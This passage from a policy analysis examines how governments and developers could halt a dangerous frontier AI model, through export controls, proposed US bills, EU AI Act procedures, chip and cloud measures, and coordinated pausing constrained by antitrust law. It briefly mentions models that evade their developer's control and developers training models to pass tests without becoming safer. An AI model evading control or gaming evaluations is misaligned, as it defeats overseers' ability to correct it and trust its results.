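The letter relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department inform a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

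Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Neither provision clearly supports the order. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for nearly all foreigners, including, for example, a Canadian accountant. It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user only sends prompts and receives replies, and never sees the model's weights or source code.

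Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. It could now argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exempt compiled software from the same rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

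#### How the suspension ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) noted that the letter mentioned no change for Fable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce removed all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

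The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had to negotiate to learn what would satisfy the government. Writing the conditions into the finding would avoid that delay.

The order also bypassed the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that no review by other departments was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had assessed the risk. Skipping the usual checks made the order fast, but Anthropic had no hearing before it lost its newest products.

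The suspension also hurt other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that firms with Fable built into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. They could switch to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

In the invented case, Developer A's host state could stop the release just as quickly. The other nine states could not, and they would have no say if the host state halted a model their hospitals used. The host state may not need a formal order. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and that OpenAI did so while objecting to the practice. Kessler later pointed out that companies that ignored the government's voluntary process knew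 what tools the government had.

### Halting powers in the American bills

Congress could replace this improvised use of export law with a power written for AI. Three proposals would do so in different ways.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Department of Homeland Security |
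| Ground | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of listed kinds | An incident outside structured testing |
| What it can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use | Systems offered to third parties |
| Status | In House committees; a sponsor is rewriting it | Pitched to lawmakers in October 2026 | In a House committee |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill set almost the same threshold for harm. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft requires a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage.

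The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary halt a model and then defend the order at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval would make a politically motivated halt harder, and it need not be slow, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day. The draft also covers fewer dangers. CNA lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

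Anthropic's draft bill would bar every other federal department from suspending a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. The June order would probably have failed the bill's test, since a method of finding flaws that rival models could also find is unlikely to threaten 50 lives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

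The FRONTIER Act has the more complete procedure. An independent evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days. Renewing the final order requires a new finding. Each order must include the conditions for ending it. If the Secretary issued a provisional order against Developer A on day 3, it would run until day 48, and a final order could extend the halt to day 138.

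A developer that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Developer A's failed model would earn $3 billion a year, or about $8.2 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would exceed the revenue by only about $1.8 million a day. Criminal liability for wilful violations is probably the stronger deterrent.

The word "imminent" could make it harder to act on a failed test. The test shows that Developer A's model can do something dangerous, but the company could argue that nobody is about to do it. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Representative Trahan's November revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the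 Infrastructure?* (2026). That power would suit a failed test much better because officials would not have to predict a catastrophe.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It would therefore not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal test.

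None of these proposals is law, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Jay Obernolte, one of its two lead authors, hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes and she was considering going ahead without him. The revised text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

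Two proposals for the new Congress go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies to hold renewable federal charters and let inspectors order emergency shutdowns. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

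### Removal from a market

A state that does not host the developer can still keep a model out of its territory. In January 2026, several states blocked or threatened to block Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Its users had been making thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation the next day. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists other responses, including demands from India and Brazil, a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general and a European Commission order to preserve documents. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

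xAI prevented Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia ended its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised more safeguards. Each government therefore got some of what it wanted at home, but users elsewhere could continue.

Just Security concludes that nobody could have stopped Grok effectively without coordination between states. This slightly overstates the case, because the June order against Anthropic shows how much a host state can do alone, but it fairly describes every other state's position. Country-by-country compliance also works better for harmful images than for dangerous capabilities. If Developer A's model can plan cyberattacks, a country that bans it is still exposed to attackers who use it from abroad.

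Coordination could at least make the response faster. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours, and that notification agreements require every state to take some minimum action under its existing laws.

#### How a ban spreads across the European Union

The EU AI Act already contains a procedure that turns one country's restriction into a ban across the Union. Articles 79 and 81 set out the steps:

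1. A national market surveillance authority has reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It checks whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond its borders, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
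3. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the others.
4. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every member state must take appropriate action against the system.
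5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the state and the company. It decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days if the case concerns an outright ban. If it upholds the measure, every member state must follow. Otherwise, the first state must withdraw it.

Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the rules on silence and objections. The restriction spreads unless a state objects, in which case the Commission decides. Under such rules, an ally of the host state could not block a response on its own.

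However, the deadlines are much too long for Developer A's release. If the authority gives the company the full 15 working days, a national ban takes effect about 21 days after the finding of non-compliance. If nobody objects within three months, the Union-wide ban would follow on about day 112, but an objection could delay it until about day 204. Even the faster route for outright bans would take about 51 days without an objection.

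#### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce their providers' duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

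A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Developer A, 3% is $600 million, a fifth of what the failed model would earn in a year. The Commission can act for the whole Union without waiting for a national authority, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

The Commission's AI Office can also supervise an AI system when the same provider made the system and its underlying model. xAI made both the Grok chatbot and its model, so a similar case today would not have to start with a single national regulator.

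Some of the Act's duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
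| Duties to disclose AI use to the public | Mostly since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | From 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products such as toys | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

For now, national authorities can use the spreading procedure mainly against forbidden practices and breaches of the disclosure rules. The new ban would cover the images at the centre of the Grok case. A frontier model with dangerous cyber abilities is the Commission's responsibility.

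The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If Developer A never sold its failed model and used it only for its own research, the Commission would probably have no power to halt it.

### Refusal of cloud hosting

Many AI companies depend on cloud providers for computing power, customers or both. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A provider could remove one model from its catalogue, which would leave the developer's own website running. It could instead close the developer's whole account, but this would also take down models that had passed their tests.

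A cloud provider can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler about a day after giving notice. Parler was back online with another host in about a month. A frontier developer would find it harder to move because it needs many thousands of specialised chips, and few companies have that many to spare. But a developer with its own data centres could ignore a cloud provider's refusal to host it.

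A cloud provider that could decide alone to refuse service to a competitor would have a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, and Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the June suspension. The agreement should therefore require cloud companies to act only after a finding, and should specify the model they must remove.

States must also be able to stop a model from running in data centres abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close a gap that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. In the invented case, the member that hosts Developer A's largest foreign data centre could order the data centre to stop running the model. Developer A could then move the work to its host state, so the order would reduce its capacity but might not end the service.

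### Suspension of chips and export licences

Governments already have the power to control chip exports. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent letters like the one to Anthropic to stop American firms from exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter can immediately stop the next shipment but does not affect chips that have already arrived.

Suppose Developer A owns 200,000 chips and expected to buy another 100,000 this year. A complete suspension of chip sales would leave it with two thirds of its planned chips. It could still release the failed model on day 30 and serve many customers, though it would have less capacity to train a successor. Suspending chip sales therefore works better as a penalty for ignoring a halt than as a way to impose one.

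Restricted chips can get past even an established control. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that allegedly helped provide them to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce blacklisted it on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over its links with Nvidia's chief executive.

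The government's aims can change as well. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. An AI agreement that relied on one state's licensing decisions could lose its leverage whenever that state made a trade deal.

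Export licences also do not restrict sales from an American chipmaker to an American developer's domestic data centre. If the host state is the main chip supplier, it needs a separate law to stop chip sales to its own developer. The other members would have leverage only if they made something the chipmaker could not replace.

### Hardware that needs several parties' consent

A halt would be harder to defy if Developer A's chips could not run without the other members' permission. Each chip would check for a digital permit before working, and the permit would be valid only if enough members had signed it with their secret keys. If the members stopped signing, each chip would shut down when its current permit expired, which would take at most a week with seven-day permits.

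Finke describes an arrangement in which any signatory could halt AI development by withholding its key. A single state could therefore stop development for a bad reason. If each of ten states independently had a 2% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

The members could instead set the number of signatures to match the vote needed for a finding. If a permit needed four of ten signatures, the chips would stop only when at least seven states refused to sign. In the earlier vote of eight against two, the host state and its ally could supply only two signatures. The eight states could therefore stop Developer A's chips against the wishes of its own government, which none of the other measures lets them do.

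The host state might never agree to install such chips, because they would let foreign governments switch off much of its AI industry, perhaps during a war. Ordinary chips lack the necessary locks, and an owner with physical access to a locked chip might find a way to remove the lock. A simple lock would also stop everything running on the chip, including models that had passed their tests. To halt only Developer A's failed model, the chip would have to identify which model it was running, and a slightly altered copy might get past the check.

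#### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley.

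Enforcement would depend on the chip supply chain. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips, and a German company makes their precision optics. Governments would also have to register the existing chips that can train models and check that nobody used them for training. Fithian argues that purchase and tax records would help locate most of these chips.

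He also argues that cheating would be hard to hide because frontier training is so large. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If halving the number of chips doubled the training time, a secret site with 5,000 chips would need 20 times as long, or more than eight years for a five-month run. Better training methods would shorten this, and a government might connect several sites, so the estimate supports a temporary limit more than a permanent one.

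The proposal would stop training, but it would not by itself halt Developer A's release, because the failed model already exists and inference-only chips would run it cheaply. Holliday says the chips could be set to run only approved models, and halting the release would require this restriction. The proposal would also allow existing models to become more useful through better tools and instructions, which do not require training.

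The authors consider a full ten-year stop only if the United States and China both want one and can verify each other's compliance. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The chips would help governments keep an agreement they wanted, but they would be much less useful for forcing one on a superpower.

### Published weights, internal use and dependence

None of these measures can recall published weights. After a developer releases them, governments can order websites to delete the files and companies to stop using the model commercially. This would deter law-abiding users but not a criminal who had kept a copy. Cloud and chip controls would still place some limits on the use of the largest models, which need more hardware than most people own. These controls would do little about a small model that runs on a laptop.

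Internal use is also hard to stop because outsiders rarely see it. An order can forbid it, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, but a market ban does not cover it. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models but did not bar its American employees from using them internally.

Governments will tolerate only a short halt if essential services depend on the model. Hospitals, banks and power companies may have built it into software that they cannot change in a day. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems would call Fable automatically. The disruption in June was manageable partly because the models were three days old and an older one remained available. Halting a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more dangerous.

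The agreement should require developers to keep an earlier model that passed its tests available throughout any halt. It should also require operators of critical services to test switching to that model once a year. If a service cannot switch safely, the council could permit named users to continue under supervision, much as Commerce restored Mythos 5 to infrastructure defenders first. Each permission should have an expiry date, because a long list of exceptions would put Developer A's failed model back in use before anyone had confirmed the fix.

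## Agreements among developers and the competition law that limits them

Developers usually know about a failed test before any government does, and they control the training and internal use that outsiders struggle to see. An agreement among them could therefore take effect sooner than a government order. But rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law, even if they are right about the danger.

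### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worked out the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* in most detail. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and pauses similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
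4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

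Unlike the strict clause in the invented case, this scheme also stops companies that have done nothing wrong. That keeps them from taking Developer A's customers and covers the possibility that their models have the same dangerous ability, but it makes pauses much more frequent. Suppose each of the four developers independently has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, and all their models count as similar. A developer that paused only for its own failures would expect 0.1 pauses a year. Under the scheme, it would expect 0.4, with about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9^4) of at least one pause in a year.

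A less burdensome rule would require the other developers to retest their similar models within 14 days and pause only those that fail. A dangerous model might then stay in use for two more weeks, so the rule suits models that a developer can still switch off.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What binds a developer | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
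|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

They like voluntary pausing least. A pausing agreement is better, but a developer could break it, pay damages and carry on. They consider a mutual auditor the most promising version for the near term and think the law should eventually require pauses.

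They also discuss three objections. A leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, which is a reason to keep some test material secret. Finally, developers could keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended. Limits on research during the pause would reduce this risk, but some safety techniques also make models more capable, so it is hard to restrict capabilities research while allowing safety research.

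In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that a pause would let Chinese developers catch up. They expected pauses to be short, American chip controls to hold China back, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason now looks weak, and Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead leaves less room for a long pause than they assumed, though a pause of a few weeks would still leave American developers ahead.

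The authors acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. Other industries provide some indirect evidence.

### Where companies have enforced safety on one another

#### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Within weeks, European and American clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global trade union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers.

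Independent engineers inspected each factory and set deadlines for repairs. If a factory refused, the brands had to warn it and then stop buying from it. A factory that the Accord declared ineligible lost the business of every signatory, so it could not replace one signatory with another. The brands also had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.

By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, about 72 per factory. When the first Accord ended in 2018, the factories had repaired roughly 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. The brands cut off more than 100 factories, a small share of the total, which suggests that the threat of losing business persuaded most owners to make repairs. The 85% figure excludes hazards that the engineers did not inspect. The Accord did not yet cover boilers in July 2017, when a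 boiler explosion at a covered factory killed 13 people.

The unions could enforce the brands' promises too. Disputes went first to a steering committee, which had 21 days to decide them. The committee had equal numbers of union and company members and a chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had neither made their suppliers carry out repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and their names remained confidential. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund that supported workers.

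The unions' cases against brands took over a year, which is too slow for a dispute over a model release, but the choice of enforcer is worth copying. The unions wanted safe factories and did not sell clothes, so they had no commercial reason to accuse a brand falsely. In an AI agreement, the enforcer could be a public body or an independent evaluator.

The brands acted as buyers and did not promise to sell fewer clothes. The closest AI equivalent would be large customers and cloud companies that agreed not to deal with a developer in breach. By the earlier calculation, buyers who account for about 13% of Developer A's revenue could make its release unprofitable in the first year.

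#### American nuclear plants

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the reports largely confidential but shares the grades among chief executives, who don't want their peers to see them at the bottom.

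The grades also affect insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute to victims' compensation after a sufficiently large accident, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their plants.

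Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut it down in March 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. In January 1988 INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of INPO's influence to the regulator's backing. Plant safety improved greatly in the 1980s, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, so it's hard to say how much INPO contributed.

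The utilities also had less reason than AI developers to distrust one another. Most had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so a plant shutdown at one company did not send its customers to another. Compulsory shared insurance might give AI developers a similar interest in one another's safety, but insurers would first need a way to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

#### Chemical plants

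The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. At first, members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

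In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting reported emissions for toxicity and facility size. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that membership could help poor performers avoid scrutiny, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

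Joining was voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that the study did not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for this and still found about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants than at comparable ones. The same researchers also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. An accident damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, which may explain the difference. If so, developers may be better at keeping voluntary promises that protect their own systems than promises that protect other people from misuse. The trade association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

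### How American antitrust law treats a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, whatever their motive or effect.

Agreements among competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing when to develop and release their products. A court could also strike down the agreement under the rule of reason. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied that test because a sports league needs some agreements among its teams, but it still struck down the league's limits on televised football games.

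Safety is a weaker defence in competition law than AI developers might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Because Congress had already chosen competition, the Court did not need to decide whether the engineers were right about safety.

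A pause after a failed test is easier to defend than the engineers' rule, which covered every project whether or not it was dangerous. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient because AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the developers. But if the developers lose, plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, and each defendant can be liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can also sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

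#### Why enforcement makes the legal case worse

A plaintiff under Section 1 of the Sherman Act has to prove that the companies agreed. Companies that each decide independently to pause are not liable under it, but their rivals have no assurance that they will stay paused. Felstead points out that the features that provide this assurance also help prove an agreement.

| What makes a pause reliable | How a plaintiff could use it | A safer arrangement |
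|---|---|---|
| A written promise to stop | It proves the agreement and its terms | A law or a regulator's order requires the stop |
| Notice of failed tests | It shows that rivals exchanged product plans | A public body sends only the technical warning |
| Mutual inspection | It shows that rivals monitored each other's output | Independent inspectors report to the government |
| Penalties for leaving | They show that rivals coerced one another | The government imposes the penalties |

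Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers make their promises independently, communicate through an auditor, and not retaliate against companies that stay out. The first two measures reduce the risk of violating competition law, but rivals can still bargain through an auditor, because one company's failure stops another company's product. The third would rule out much of collective enforcement. If three developers agreed to deny Developer A access to something they control, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved the defence those clients received. Large customers that compete with one another could face the same problem if they jointly refused to buy from Developer A.

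The law firm Holland & Knight points out that companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together but set their own development schedules. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge some joint research by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. But the Act generally does not protect promises to restrict a member's other research, so it would do little to protect an agreement to pause development.

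### The European Union's rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI development fits those words closely. A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Developer A, the maximum would be $2 billion.

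The Commission has applied the rule to technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. The three carmakers had developed ways to clean diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. The case differs from an AI pause, which would hold back a dangerous product rather than a safer one, but it shows that the Commission doesn't confine the rule to prices and sales.

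European law has one clear advantage for developers, because it contains a written exception. Under Article 101(3), an agreement can be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable.
- The companies do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

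A short pause on one dangerous capability might meet the conditions, since preventing a cyberattack protects the developers' customers as well as everyone else. An open-ended slowdown by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last two. The companies normally have to assess this themselves and prove their case if challenged, though the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

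The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed some professional rules that restrict competition but serve a legitimate public purpose. In 2023 it held that this reasoning does not protect agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A pause agreement might be one of these, so relying on the public-purpose argument would be risky.

Companies are generally not responsible under Article 101 if a law compels their conduct and leaves them no choice. But an American waiver or a European exemption would protect a developer only under the competition law of the jurisdiction that granted it. The ten states in the invented case would each need to make the pause lawful in their own territory. This is another reason to have governments order the halt, since each can do so under its own law.

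### The dispute over an exemption

American developers brought the issue into politics in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed its general aim the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

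The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to the companies agreeing among themselves. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' posts as public acceptance.

Musk's post said only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the whole plan. That seems a thin basis for an agreement, and American courts usually require more than similar behaviour by competitors to find one. But the antitrust class action shows how quickly talk of a pause can lead to litigation. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that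 on 16 November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's case from the others. That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

#### The case for and against an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between companies or at least allow them through a "narrow waiver". The argument for a waiver is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear years of litigation. Altman disagreed that companies had to wait for an exemption before starting to show that they were developing AI safely. By October the companies' request seemed broader. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

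Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He worries that established companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

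Safety agreements among leading developers could keep out new competitors. For example, four developers could agree on tests that cost $50 million per model, which each could easily afford but a new company could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but a good rule would not depend on his sincerity.

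Other critics think existing law is sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that antitrust law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, agrees that companies don't need an exemption for it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said that existing laws already apply to dangerous AI products.

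The two sides partly mean different things by cooperation, and most of the legal uncertainty is about agreements to stop a model. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and the exchange of threat information lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. On that view, Kanter is right about testing, but a company that relied on his statement to join a pause would be taking a serious risk.

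#### Guidance, review and legislation

Lawyers have proposed less sweeping ways to reduce that uncertainty. Felstead wants new federal guidance on cooperation among competitors to explain when courts could judge a pause by the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry on such guidance. In a similar 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical warnings about attacks. Mondaq calls that statement a useful model but notes it does not necessarily settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

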